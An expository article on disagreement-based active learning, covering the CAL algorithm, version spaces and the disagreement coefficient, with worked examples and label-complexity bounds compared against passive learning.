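# Disagreement-based active learning and the region of disagreement

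## Learning a classifier when labels are expensive

In active learning, a machine learning algorithm chooses which examples a person, or some other costly source, will label. The task is usually classification, in which the algorithm learns to use a description of something, such as the text of a web page or the structure of a molecule, to predict its correct category, called its label. In ordinary supervised learning, somebody labels a set of examples first, and an algorithm then fits a rule to them. An active learner starts with unlabelled examples and requests labels one at a time, so that each answer can affect the next request. Disagreement-based active learning is a family of methods built on the principle that a label is worth requesting only if two rules that both fit every answer so far would classify the example differently.

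Active learning chooses carefully which examples to label because labelling takes so much human time. Hanneke's *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) gives the example of a program that sorts web pages into news and everything else. A crawler can quickly collect millions of pages, but a person has to read each page to label it, and the reading takes up nearly all the time. Labelling speech is even more work, because someone must go through the recorded waveform and mark where each phoneme begins and ends, as Dasgupta's 2011 survey *Two faces of active learning* describes. Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) cites the image collection ImageNet, whose roughly 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years to label.

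Labels can be slow to obtain even when they don't come from people. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) studies an electrical power system that is secure under some combinations of loads and at risk of brownout under others. Labeling a combination as secure or at risk requires solving equations, which takes a long time.

### Rules, errors and random samples

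Suppose there are only two labels, + and −. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns one of them to every possible input. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner will consider. Whoever sets up the problem chooses H before the learner sees any labels. If each input is a number, H might contain all thresholds, which are rules that give + to every number at or above some cut-off w and − to every number below it. If inputs are points in the plane, H might contain every rule that gives + to one side of a straight line and − to the other.

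The theory assumes that inputs and their labels come from some fixed probability distribution P, which the learner does not know. The error rate of a hypothesis h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from P:

err(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y],

where X is the input and Y its label. A hypothesis with error 0.02 gets one fresh example in fifty wrong. Since P is unknown, nobody can compute this number directly. What one can do is draw a random labelled sample, that is, n examples taken independently from P together with their labels, and count how many of them h gets wrong. The fraction wrong in the sample estimates the true error rate. It does so reliably because the sample is random, a condition that causes trouble as soon as the learner starts picking its own examples.

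The lowest error rate of any hypothesis in H is called the best error rate, ν. In the realizable case, which Dasgupta calls "separable", some hypothesis in H labels every example correctly, so ν is zero. The agnostic case drops that assumption. Labels may be wrong, the same input may be + on one occasion and − on another, or H may contain no good rule. The learner can then only try to come close to the best hypothesis in H.

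A learner that works from random data cannot be guaranteed to find the exact best hypothesis, and no guarantee about its result can be certain, because the sample might be very unrepresentative. The standard goal therefore allows an excess error ε and a probability of failure δ. The learner should return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ν + ε. For example, if ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the error should be at most 6 per cent.

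### How many random labels are enough

In passive learning, the learner trains on randomly drawn examples that are all labeled. This is the baseline for evaluating active learning methods.

In the realizable case, suppose the learner returns any hypothesis that agrees with all m labels in its sample. It could then return a bad hypothesis, one with error above ε, that happens to agree with every label. A given bad hypothesis agrees with the label of one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with the labels of m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, this bound is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. But the sample has to rule out every bad hypothesis. If H contains N hypotheses, the probability that any bad one agrees with all m labels is at most N·e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

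That formula breaks down for thresholds because there are infinitely many of them. But most thresholds differ only trivially on any given sample, so the number of different labellings the class can produce matters more than the number of thresholds. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis and written d, measures this as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single number either label, but no threshold gives + to the smaller of two numbers and − to the larger, so d = 1. For intervals, with + inside and − outside, d = 2. An interval can cover both of two numbers, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot cover the outer two of three numbers and leave out the middle one. When a class can label a set of inputs in every way, the labels of some of them carry no information about the rest, and a class that can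 do this for sets of any size cannot be learned in the sense above. As Zhu records, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

With d in place of ln N, and leaving aside logarithmic factors and the modest dependence on δ, passive learning needs on the order of

d/ε labels in the realizable case, and d(ν + ε)/ε² labels in the agnostic case.

Dasgupta writes the agnostic figure as the equivalent sum d/ε + dν/ε². The squared term comes from comparing hypotheses that all make mistakes. Telling an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 6 per cent means estimating both to within a point, and the fraction of mistakes in a sample of m examples varies by about √(ν/m). Reducing that variation below ε takes about ν/ε² examples. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 1,000 labels if some hypothesis is perfect, 6,000 if the best one errs 5 per cent of the time, and 21,000 if it errs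 20 per cent of the time. Constants would change these figures, but not the way they grow. Halving ε doubles the number of labels needed in the realizable case and roughly quadruples it in the agnostic case whenever ν is much larger than ε.

### Choosing from a stream or from a pool

In passive learning, every example drawn comes with a label. Cohn and colleagues pointed out that a learner can instead draw an unlabelled input first and then decide whether to request its label. Active learning theory counts only the label requests, not the inputs drawn. The label complexity is the number of requests needed to reach a stated error with a stated confidence.

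In an older line of work, the learner could construct any input and ask for its label. Cohn and colleagues saw a risk in this when the input distribution P is unknown, because the constructed inputs may look quite unlike the ones the classifier will meet later. If the learner instead draws inputs from P and skips the uninformative ones, every input it asks about is one that P produced.

Real unlabelled examples can reach the learner in two ways. In the stream setting, they arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to request each label. In the pool setting, the learner has the whole collection from the start, so it can search for the most useful example to label next, taking earlier answers into account. The basic disagreement rule, CAL (after the initials of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner), only requires a decision about the current example, so it runs on a stream. A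 learner with a pool can also apply it by going through the examples in random order.

In either setting, the labels a learner has chosen to request are no longer a random sample, so the guarantees for passive learning do not cover them. Dasgupta calls this sampling bias and regards it as the most fundamental difficulty in the field. In his example, the data lie in four clumps along a line, with 90 per cent in the two outer clumps. A learner fits a threshold to a few random labels, which probably all come from the outer clumps, and then requests labels only for examples near its current threshold. The threshold starts in one of the small middle clumps and all later requests fall there too, so the learner never requests a label from the other small clump. It ends with a 5 per cent error however many labels it requests, although another threshold has an error of only 2.5 per cent.

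### Binary search for a threshold

For thresholds on a line, in the realizable case, a learner can choose which labels to request and keep the full passive guarantee by using binary search. It draws about 1/ε unlabelled numbers from P and sorts them. Because some threshold is correct for all of them, their hidden labels are a run of −'s followed by a run of +'s, and the learner only has to find where they switch. It first requests the label of the middle number. If that label is +, every larger number must also be +, and the learner next asks about the number a quarter of the way along. If it is −, every smaller number must also be −, and the learner next asks about the number three quarters of the way along. Each answer halves the range in which the switch can lie.

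Once the search stops, every number in the collection has its correct label, although the learner requested very few labels. The learner then has the same labelled sample as a passive learner that requested every label, so it can return the same hypothesis with the same guarantee. Sampling bias does not arise, because the sample includes the inferred labels as well as the requested ones.

With m numbers there are m + 1 places where the switch could fall, so the search needs at most log₂(m + 1) requests, rounded up. No cleverer scheme improves on this in the worst case, since an answer with two possible values cannot be sure of eliminating more than half of the remaining places. Setting m = 1/ε and ignoring constants gives these counts:

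| Target error ε | Labels bought by a passive learner | Labels bought by binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

At an error of 10 per cent, binary search's advantage over passive learning hardly matters. But cutting the error a thousandfold multiplies the number of labels passive learning needs by a thousand, while adding only about ten to binary search. The literature calls this reduction from about 1/ε labels to about log(1/ε) an exponential improvement, and it became the standard against which researchers measure other active learning methods.

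The search depends heavily on the realizable assumption. A wrong answer to the first query would discard the half of the line that contains the right threshold, and every later query would be wasted. Dasgupta holds that a similar approach can still work with imperfect labels if it is used carefully, and much of the subject concerns how to do that.

### From version spaces to a theory

Binary search keeps track of the thresholds that could still be correct. The idea of doing the same for arbitrary rules predates active learning theory. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method that keeps every rule consistent with the training examples so far, a set called the version space, and removes the rules that conflict with each new example. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Cohn and colleagues, drawing on Mitchell's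 later work, used the idea to choose which inputs to label. They defined a region of uncertainty, now usually called the region of disagreement, as the inputs on which two surviving rules differ, and requested labels only there. They tried an approximate version on neural networks, but offered no general bound on how many labels the method would request. Early guarantees covered particular cases, chiefly flat separators through the centre of a sphere with the data spread evenly over its surface. A theory for arbitrary classes took shape with Dasgupta's work on the realizable case in 2005, an agnostic method by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford in 2006, and Hanneke's bounds on that method in 2007.

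Dasgupta's early paper *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* showed that the gain from binary search does not automatically carry over from thresholds to other classes, even to intervals, which raise the VC dimension only from 1 to 2. Suppose the line is divided into 1/ε stretches, each holding a share ε of the data, and the true rule gives + on exactly one of them. A − label rules out only the stretch it came from. With ε = 0.01 there are 100 stretches, so however a learner chooses its queries, it needs about 50 labels to have an even chance of finding the positive stretch, compared with 7 labels for a threshold.

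If the true interval covers a fifth of the data, random requests find a + after about five tries on average. The learner can then run a binary search in each direction from that point, and it finds both ends after about twenty labels in all. Only the true rule has changed, since the class and the distribution of inputs are the same as before. So the VC dimension, which governs the passive sample size, cannot by itself predict how many labels an active learner will save.

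Practical results have been just as uneven. Hanneke notes that the same active methods save many labels in some applications and none in others, and sometimes do worse than random sampling. Zhu reports that exponential gains have appeared mostly for fairly simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and under favourable noise. Most inputs, such as images and web pages, also have no middle element to ask about first, as numbers on a line do. A general method therefore needs another way to choose its questions, and a quantity besides d to predict how many it will ask.

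## The basic rule of asking only where consistent hypotheses disagree

For each new example, CAL checks only whether the labels it already has determine the new example's label. This check makes sense for any hypothesis class, including those with no middle element to ask about first.

### The region of disagreement

If Z is the set of labelled examples a learner has collected so far, the version space is

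V = {h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in Z}.

Any set V of hypotheses, whether or not it is a version space, has a region of disagreement:

DIS(V) = {x : there are h and h′ in V with h(x) ≠ h′(x)}.

V is a set of rules, and DIS(V) is the set of inputs on which at least two of those rules disagree. One rule that labels an input differently from all the others is enough to put that input in DIS(V). As labels eliminate rules from V, DIS(V) can shrink but never grow, because any two remaining rules that disagree on an input were already in V.

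Suppose each hypothesis labels points + inside some axis-parallel rectangle and − outside it, and that (2, 2) and (4, 3) are labeled + while (6, 2) and (3, 6) are labeled −. Every rectangle consistent with these labels contains both + points, so all consistent hypotheses label the whole box between them +. They also all label (7, 3) −, because a rectangle containing both (2, 2) and (7, 3) would also contain (6, 2), which is −. They disagree about (5, 3), because some consistent rectangles end at 4 on the horizontal axis and others extend to 5. Of these points, the rule requests a label only for (5, 3).

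### CAL step by step

The learner starts with V₀ = H, the whole class, and takes unlabelled examples one at a time. When the t-th example, xₜ, arrives, the learner does the following.

1. It checks whether xₜ lies in DIS(Vₜ₋₁), which means that two surviving hypotheses give xₜ different labels.
2. If so, it requests the label and discards every hypothesis that gives xₜ the other one. The remaining hypotheses form Vₜ.
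3. If not, it infers that xₜ has the label on which all survivors agree, and Vₜ is the same as Vₜ₋₁.

When it stops, the learner returns any surviving hypothesis. Hsu (2010), in *Algorithms for Active Learning*, stops the procedure after a fixed number of examples. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, stop it after a fixed number of label requests, which suits a limited labelling budget. In both versions, every request eliminates at least one hypothesis whichever label comes back, because the learner requests a label only when surviving hypotheses disagree about it.

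In the realizable case, every inferred label is correct. Let h* be a hypothesis in H that labels every example correctly. It belongs to V₀, which is all of H, and it stays in every later Vₜ because a request eliminates only hypotheses that contradict the correct label and an inference eliminates none. So when the surviving hypotheses agree about an example, they give it the same label as h*, which is the correct one.

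The same argument shows that skipping a label loses no information. If all surviving hypotheses agree on xₜ, a passive learner that sees its label discards none of them. After every example, CAL therefore has the same version space as a learner that saw every label. It keeps the full passive guarantee and avoids sampling bias, as binary search does for thresholds, and it never requests more labels than the passive learner.

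Any surviving hypothesis h differs from h* only inside DIS(V), so its error is at most the probability of DIS(V), as Cohn and colleagues observed. The learner can estimate that probability from unlabelled examples alone. If it draws 10,000 fresh unlabelled examples and 50 of them fall in the region, the error of every surviving hypothesis is probably not much above half a per cent.

All of this depends on h* being in H. If no hypothesis is perfect, or a label is wrong, the learner may discard the best hypothesis early on. Hsu points out that the learner would not detect this, because CAL always finds a hypothesis that fits the labels it has, even when no hypothesis in H fits the true labels.

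CAL may also save no labels. Hanneke considers rectangles when every label so far is −. Any unlabelled point could lie inside a tiny rectangle that contains none of the labelled points, so the region of disagreement is the whole plane except for the labelled ones. If inputs have a continuous distribution and the true rectangle has probability zero, the learner never sees a +. It then requests every label, and the region keeps probability 1.

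### Checking for disagreement with two fits

The labelled examples already determine which hypotheses survive, so the learner doesn't need to list them. This matters for classes such as thresholds or lines, which contain infinitely many hypotheses. Hsu replaces the check in step 1 with two attempts to fit the data. The learner looks for a hypothesis in H that agrees with all the labels so far and gives the new example x a +, then for one that agrees with the same labels and gives x a −.

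If both attempts succeed, they produce two survivors that differ on x, so x is in the region of disagreement and the learner requests its label. If only one attempt succeeds, every survivor gives x that attempt's label, and the learner infers it. In the realizable case, at least one attempt succeeds because h* always fits. Conversely, if x is in the region, one survivor labels it + and another labels it −, so both attempts succeed. The two-fit test therefore gives the same answer as a search through the whole version space.

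Any routine that returns a consistent hypothesis, or reports that there is none, will do for both fits. Dasgupta writes this version of CAL around such a routine as a black box, with no other access to the class. For flat separators, the routine is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It looks for weights w and an offset b that satisfy

yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ),

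where yᵢ is +1 or −1. The learner solves this once with the new example labelled +1 and once with it labelled −1. Since inferred labels never change the version space, it can leave them out of the program. After 5,000 examples and 40 requests, each program has 41 constraints.

For rectangles, once there is at least one + example, neither fit needs optimisation. The + fit succeeds if the smallest rectangle around x and all the + examples contains no − example. The − fit succeeds if x lies outside the smallest rectangle around the + examples alone. Other classes are much harder, and for some, even finding one consistent hypothesis is a serious computational problem. With noisy labels there may be no consistent hypothesis, so methods for that case use routines that count errors instead.

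### A threshold on the unit interval

Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], the class consists of thresholds, and the correct threshold is 0.5. The surviving thresholds always form an interval. It runs from the largest number known to be − up to the smallest number known to be +. The region of disagreement is the same interval, so the probability that the next example falls in it is simply its length. Here is what happens with six examples:

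| Example | Surviving thresholds before | What the learner does | Surviving thresholds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 to 1 | requests the label, receives + | 0 to 0.62 |
| 0.27 | 0 to 0.62 | requests the label, receives − | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| 0.81 | 0.27 to 0.62 | infers + | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.62 | requests the label, receives − | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| 0.12 | 0.44 to 0.62 | infers − | 0.44 to 0.62 |
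| 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.62 | requests the label, receives + | 0.44 to 0.55 |

The learner has six correct labels and requested four of them. Any threshold between 0.44 and 0.55 has an error of at most 0.11, and the learner has an 11 per cent chance of requesting the next example's label.

To find the expected number of label requests in a longer run, suppose the learner has seen n examples and a new one arrives. The learner requests its label exactly when no earlier example lies between it and 0.5, which means the new example is the closest to 0.5 on its side among all n + 1 examples.

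Consider the right-hand side. One of the n + 1 examples is the closest on the right unless all of them fell on the left, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Since the examples come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the closest one. The new example is therefore the closest on the right with probability (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). The same holds on the left, and adding the two gives

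P(request after n examples) = (2 − 1/2ⁿ)/(n + 1).

With n = 0 this is 1, because the learner knows nothing yet. After the first few examples it is very nearly 2/(n + 1), which is 20 per cent for the tenth example and 0.2 per cent for the thousandth.

The expected number of requests over 1,000 examples is the sum of these probabilities, which is 2(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1,000) minus a correction very close to 2 ln 2. This is 14.97 − 1.39, or about 13.6 labels. About 4.5 of those requests fall among the first ten examples, another 4.5 among the next ninety, and 4.6 among the last nine hundred. A passive learner would use all 1,000 labels.

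Binary search on a pool of 1,000 numbers needs at most 10 labels. CAL needs about four more because it must decide on each example as it arrives. Each doubling of the number of examples adds one request to binary search and about 1.4 to CAL, so for a million examples binary search needs 20 labels and CAL about 27. The even spread of inputs hardly matters, because the derivation used only the facts that half the probability lies on each side of the correct threshold and that no two examples coincide. If the correct threshold were at the very end of the range, CAL would close in from one side only and need about 7.5 labels for 1,000 examples.

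Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, reach the same kind of logarithmic growth by a rougher argument that is easier to extend to other classes. A requested example is equally likely to fall anywhere in the surviving interval. Half the time it falls in the middle half, and then either label leaves at most three quarters of the interval. After 25 such cuts, an interval of length 1 is shorter than 0.001, so 50 requests are enough on average. The true average is about 15, because requests outside the middle half also remove something and many inside it remove more than a quarter. The argument needs only that a random request from the region reliably removes a fair share of it, and the disagreement coefficient measures whether that holds for other classes.

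### The neural-network version of 1994

The first experiments with the rule are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what happens when the test can't be carried out exactly. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (Atlas, Cohn and Ladner, 1989) proposed the approach for training neural networks on the power-system problem, and their 1994 article added the formal definitions and further tests. Training a neural network produces one set of weights that fits the data, but it doesn't show whether another set would fit equally well and label a new input differently.

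Requesting labels wherever a single trained network is unsure, for example where its output lies between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, can miss parts of the region of disagreement. In an example from Cohn and colleagues, the correct + region consisted of two separate triangles, and the initial random sample happened to include no + from one of them. The trained network was confidently wrong about that triangle, and the learner was still ignoring it after ten rounds of requests. One network's uncertainty is a poor guide to the disagreement among all the networks that fit the data, and standard training tends to draw sharp boundaries even where there are no data.

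They therefore trained two networks on the same labelled examples, a "most specific" one meant to give + to as few inputs as possible and a "most general" one meant to give + to as many as possible. For the specific network, they added random unlabelled inputs marked −, and reduced the influence of these background examples as the network came to fit the real ones. For the general network, they marked the background inputs +. The learner requested a label wherever the two networks disagreed. This follows Mitchell's method of tracking a version space by its most specific and most general members, with one network standing in for each set.

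If both networks fit the data, every input on which they differ is in the region of disagreement. But two networks cannot represent every rule that fits, so they may agree on some inputs in the region. Cohn and colleagues kept the batches of new labels small so that one part of the region did not take up too many labels.

Cohn and colleagues tried the system on three tasks. On the two triangles, with 15 batches of 10 labels, it did consistently better than random sampling, while the single-network shortcut gave erratic results. The second task was a threshold function of 25 inputs. Curves fitted to the errors imply that, with 150 labels, random sampling had an error of about 13 per cent and the two-network method about 4 per cent. Cohn and colleagues described the improvement as almost exponential. An exponential curve did fit the two-network results very closely, but it also fitted the random-sampling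 results nearly as well as the slower curve expected from theory did. The shape of the curves is therefore weaker evidence than the gap between them.

The third task, the power system, had four inputs. The networks started with labels for 500 random examples and then received one further batch, chosen either at random or from the region where the two networks differed. With 800 labels in all, the error was 5.17 per cent with examples from that region and 5.47 per cent with random ones. With 2,500 labels, it was 4.21 and 4.82 per cent. The article reports relative reductions in error of 10.7 per cent in the smaller test and 12.6 per cent in the larger. Its error rates match the second figure but imply about 5.5 per cent for the first. These gains are modest, though with a single batch the learner could adapt only once. In the 25-input task, splitting the same work into smaller, more frequent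 batches reduced the error.

Cohn and colleagues also saw a limit that doesn't appear in the threshold example. Different large networks that fit the labels can be wrong in different places, so the region of disagreement may cover nearly all inputs even when each of these networks has a small error. In that case the learner requests almost every label until it has nearly finished learning, so the rule saves few labels.

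### Mellow and aggressive learners

Dasgupta calls CAL a mellow learner because it requests any label it cannot infer, however uninformative. An aggressive learner looks for the most informative label. Suppose that thresholds between 0.44 and 0.62 survive and the number 0.61 arrives, so CAL requests its label. If all the surviving thresholds are equally plausible, the label is + with probability 17 in 18, which would shorten the interval only from 0.18 to 0.17. An aggressive learner with a pool would instead choose a number near 0.53, whose label removes about half the interval either way.

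Querying any example in the region of disagreement, rather than choosing the most informative one, wastes few labels for thresholds but can waste many more when the inputs have many dimensions. Hsu considers flat separators through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with the data spread evenly over its surface. Some query always eliminates a constant fraction of the bad hypotheses, but CAL queries whichever example from the region comes next. It therefore requests roughly √d times as many labels as necessary, or about ten times as many in 100 dimensions.

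The mellow learner needs exponentially fewer labels in a wide range of cases. Dasgupta found this surprising, since one might expect so undemanding a learner to save a constant fraction at best. The mellow approach is also practical, because it considers one example at a time without comparing candidates and decides whether to request each label by fitting two models. Dasgupta's aggressive method from 2005 needs fewer labels on some problems, but Hsu described it as computationally intractable and left open whether anyone could make it practical.

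Imperfect labels are another reason to use a mellow learner. Since CAL requests a label for every example that falls in the current region, those examples are a random sample of the region, and a learner can use them to estimate how often each hypothesis errs there. The examples an aggressive learner picks are not representative of the region. As of Dasgupta's 2011 survey, only mellow methods were known to work when no hypothesis is perfect.

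Some learners fall in between. Cohn and colleagues noted that an input at the edge of the region may separate only a few rules from the rest, and they pointed to work by MacKay that weighs how many rules are on each side. Hsu and Langford, in *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, describe a later method that replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability of requesting a label, which rises with how useful the example is.

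## The disagreement coefficient and the number of labels needed

CAL requests a label whenever an example falls in the region of disagreement, so the number of requests depends on how fast that region shrinks. With thresholds, it shrinks about as fast as the error of the remaining rules. With very short intervals, it hardly shrinks until the learner finds a positive example, even though the VC dimension is only 2. In 2007 Hanneke proposed the disagreement coefficient, a number that distinguishes such cases. It now appears in most label bounds for CAL and the algorithms derived from it.

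### Distances, balls and the coefficient

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they label a random input differently:

ρ(h, h′) = P[h(X) ≠ h′(X)].

If inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], the thresholds 0.50 and 0.53 are 0.03 apart. The definition of distance does not use labels, so a learner can estimate any distance from unlabelled examples. In the realizable case, the distance from h to h* is the error rate of h, because h* labels everything correctly.

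The ball of radius r around h* contains every hypothesis within that distance:

B(h*, r) = {h ∈ H : ρ(h, h*) ≤ r}.

When r is small, every rule in the ball is nearly as good as h*, but the rules may go wrong in different places. The region of disagreement of the ball, DIS(B(h*, r)), takes in all of those places. The disagreement coefficient compares the probability of this region with the radius:

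θ(r₀) = the supremum, over all r > r₀, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r.

The supremum is the largest value of the ratio, or the value it approaches if there is no largest. The cut-off r₀ is usually the target error ε, since a learner that will stop at error ε does not need finer distinctions. When θ is written without a cut-off, the cut-off is zero or clear from the context. By this definition, rules within distance r of h* disagree on at most a fraction θr of the inputs, for every r above the cut-off.

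If θ is 2, the rules with an error of at most 1 per cent together disagree on at most 2 per cent of inputs, so they make their mistakes in much the same places. If θ is 100, there may be no input on which all the rules that are 99 per cent correct agree. Cohn and colleagues described the second situation when they observed that large networks fitting the same labels can be wrong in different places. Since no probability exceeds 1, θ(r₀) is never more than 1/r₀.

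The size of a finite class also bounds θ. If two rules disagree on an input, at least one of them differs from h* there. For the rules within distance r of h*, the region of disagreement is therefore covered by the sets where each rule differs from h*, and each of those sets has probability at most r. With N rules besides h*, the region has probability at most Nr, so θ is at most N. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz describe a kind of class that reaches this bound. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, h* labels them all −, and each of 100 other rules labels a different input + and the rest −. Every rule is within 0.01 of h*, and together they disagree with h* on all 100 inputs, so θ is 100.

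### Thresholds, intervals and linear separators

For thresholds, let a be the correct cut-off. If a threshold is within distance r of the correct one, at most a share r of the inputs lies between it and a. All such thresholds therefore agree outside two stretches, one on each side of a, that each hold at most a share r of the inputs. The region of disagreement has probability at most 2r, so θ is at most 2 for any input distribution and target. If a is at the very end of the range, only one stretch exists and θ is 1. That explains why CAL, run on 1,000 examples, requested about 13.6 labels for a threshold in the middle and about 7.5 for one at the end.

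Now suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and the true rule labels points + on an interval of width w. There are two cases, depending on how r compares with w.

If r is smaller than w, any interval in the ball must overlap the true one, because an interval that didn't would misclassify the whole true interval. The ends of an interval in the ball can be off by at most r in total, so the disputed inputs lie within r of one of the true interval's ends. These inputs cover at most four stretches of length r, so the ratio is at most 4.

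If r is larger than w, the ball also contains very short intervals at every point of the line. Such a rule differs from the target only on the true interval, which has probability w, and on its own very short one. Every input is then in dispute, and the ratio is 1/r, which is largest just above r = w. Overall, θ is about max(1/w, 4), which is 5 for an interval that covers a fifth of the inputs and 100 for one that covers a hundredth. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that θ(ε) equals 1/ε, the largest value it can have, when the interval is a single point.

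The last case is a flat separator through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with inputs spread uniformly over the surface. Two separators at an angle α to each other differ on two wedges that together cover a fraction α/π of the sphere. The ball of radius r thus contains all separators tilted by at most πr from the true one, which is 1.8 degrees for r = 0.01. The inputs on which these separators disagree form a band extending about πr on either side of the true boundary.

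If its width is fixed, that band covers a larger share of the sphere as the dimension d grows, because in many dimensions nearly all the surface lies close to any given equator, with a typical point only about 1/√d away. For small r the share is close to 2.5r√d, and θ grows like √d, the order given in Hanneke's 2007 paper. θ is 2 on a circle, 7.3 in ten dimensions and 25 in a hundred.

This value depends as much on the even spread of the inputs as on the class. Zhu notes that even for linear classifiers, bounds on this coefficient exist only under further assumptions, such as inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. Suppose the inputs are 100 equally likely points on a circle in the plane, and the separator may be any line. For each point, some line separates it from the rest, so if the true rule labels every point −, θ is again 100. Hanneke and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax Analysis of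 Active Learning* that the largest θ over all distributions equals the star number, which depends only on the class.

### Why each halving of the error costs the same

A cancellation converts the disagreement coefficient into a label count. Suppose every surviving hypothesis is within distance r of h*, and the goal is to eliminate those farther than r/2.

A passive learner would need about d/r more random examples for this, leaving constants and logarithms aside. CAL has the same version space as the passive learner after every example, so it needs to see the same number. But it requests only the labels of examples in DIS(V). Since V lies inside B(h*, r), that region has probability at most θr. The number of requests is therefore about

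(d/r) × θr = θd.

The radius has dropped out. Later halvings take more examples, but CAL requests a smaller share of them, and the two effects balance. Going from r = 1 down to r = ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is about

θ · d · log₂(1/ε) labels.

For separators on the sphere in ten dimensions, with d = 10 and θ = 7.3, some of the halvings look like this:

| Distance r at the start | Examples needed, d/r | Largest share requested, θr | Labels requested |
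|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 73% | 73 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 7.3% | 73 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.73% | 73 |

In the first few halvings, the bound θr is above 1 and therefore uninformative, and CAL may request every label. This adds little to the total. The number of examples doubles from one halving to the next, so all the halvings before r reaches 1/θ require about θd labels in total.

CAL reduces only the number of labels needed. It still has to examine about d/ε unlabelled examples, so at ε = 0.001 it examines about 10,000 examples and requests about 730 labels.

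### The theorem with its logarithms

The rough count assumes that the d/r examples eliminate every hypothesis beyond r/2, and that this succeeds in every round. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz give a short proof that covers both points for a finite class of N hypotheses, with explicit constants. In each round, their learner waits until k examples have fallen in the current region of disagreement, requests their labels, and discards every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong. It stops when the region has probability at most ε.

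Δ is the probability of the region of disagreement at the start of a round. The proof shows that the round probably cuts Δ in half.

1. Call a surviving hypothesis bad if its distance from h* is more than Δ/(2θ). All of its mistakes lie inside the region, since h* also survives. So within the region it errs on more than a share 1/(2θ) of the inputs.
2. The k examples are a random sample from the region. A bad hypothesis gets all of them right with probability at most (1 − 1/(2θ))^k, which is less than e^(−k/(2θ)).
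3. There are at most N bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives the round is at most N·e^(−k/(2θ)).
4. If none does, all survivors lie in the ball of radius Δ/(2θ). By the definition of θ, the region of disagreement of that ball has probability at most θ × Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2.

With n = log₂(1/ε) rounds, rounded up, the learner can allow each round a failure probability of δ/n. Setting N·e^(−k/(2θ)) equal to δ/n gives k = 2θ ln(nN/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner therefore finishes after at most

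2θ · log₂(1/ε) · ln(N log₂(1/ε)/δ) labels,

apart from rounding. CAL, which updates after every label instead of after k of them, has a region no larger than the batch learner's at any moment, so on the same stream of examples it requests no more labels. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) quotes a bound of the same order from Hsu's thesis and sets it beside the passive figure of (1/ε) ln(N/δ). The dependence on ε has gone from 1/ε to a logarithm, provided that θ is finite.

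For a million equally spaced thresholds with θ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives 10 rounds of 77 labels at ε = 0.001, or 770 in all, compared with a passive bound of about 16,800. At ε = 0.0001, it gives 14 rounds of 78 labels, or 1,092 in all, compared with about 168,000.

These are guarantees, and an actual run needs far fewer labels. On evenly spread inputs, the expected probability of CAL's region of disagreement falls to 0.001 after about 2,000 examples, by which time CAL has requested about 15 labels on average. Much of the gap comes from step 3, which adds up the risks from a million thresholds as if they were unrelated, although neighbouring thresholds are nearly always kept or eliminated together.

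For infinite classes the VC dimension takes over from N. A standard result, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) states for linear separators, is that on the order of (d ln(1/η) + ln(1/δ))/η correctly labelled random examples are enough for every consistent hypothesis to have error at most η. It matters here that the result covers every consistent hypothesis, and not only one that a learner happens to pick. Step 1 needs η = 1/(2θ) inside the region, so one round costs on the order of θ(d ln(2θ) + ln(n/δ)) labels. Over all rounds this makes the label complexity of CAL, up to a constant factor,

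θ(ε) · [d ln(2θ(ε)) + ln(log₂(1/ε)/δ)] · log₂(1/ε).

The theorem's bound has a factor of ln(2θ) and a confidence term that the rough count lacks. In the ten-dimensional separator problem with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the rough count is about 490 labels, and the full expression is about 1,500, ignoring its constant.

### What the bound gives in each case

The next table uses the rough label counts θd log₂(1/ε) for active learning and d/ε for passive learning, so that both columns omit the same kind of factor.

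| Problem | d | θ | Passive, ε = 0.01 | CAL bound, ε = 0.01 | Passive, ε = 0.0001 | CAL bound, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 100 | 13 | 10,000 | 27 |
| Interval covering a fifth | 2 | 5 | 200 | 66 | 20,000 | 130 |
| Interval covering a hundredth | 2 | 100 | 200 | 1,300 | 20,000 | 2,700 |
| Separator, 10 dimensions | 10 | 7.3 | 1,000 | 490 | 100,000 | 970 |
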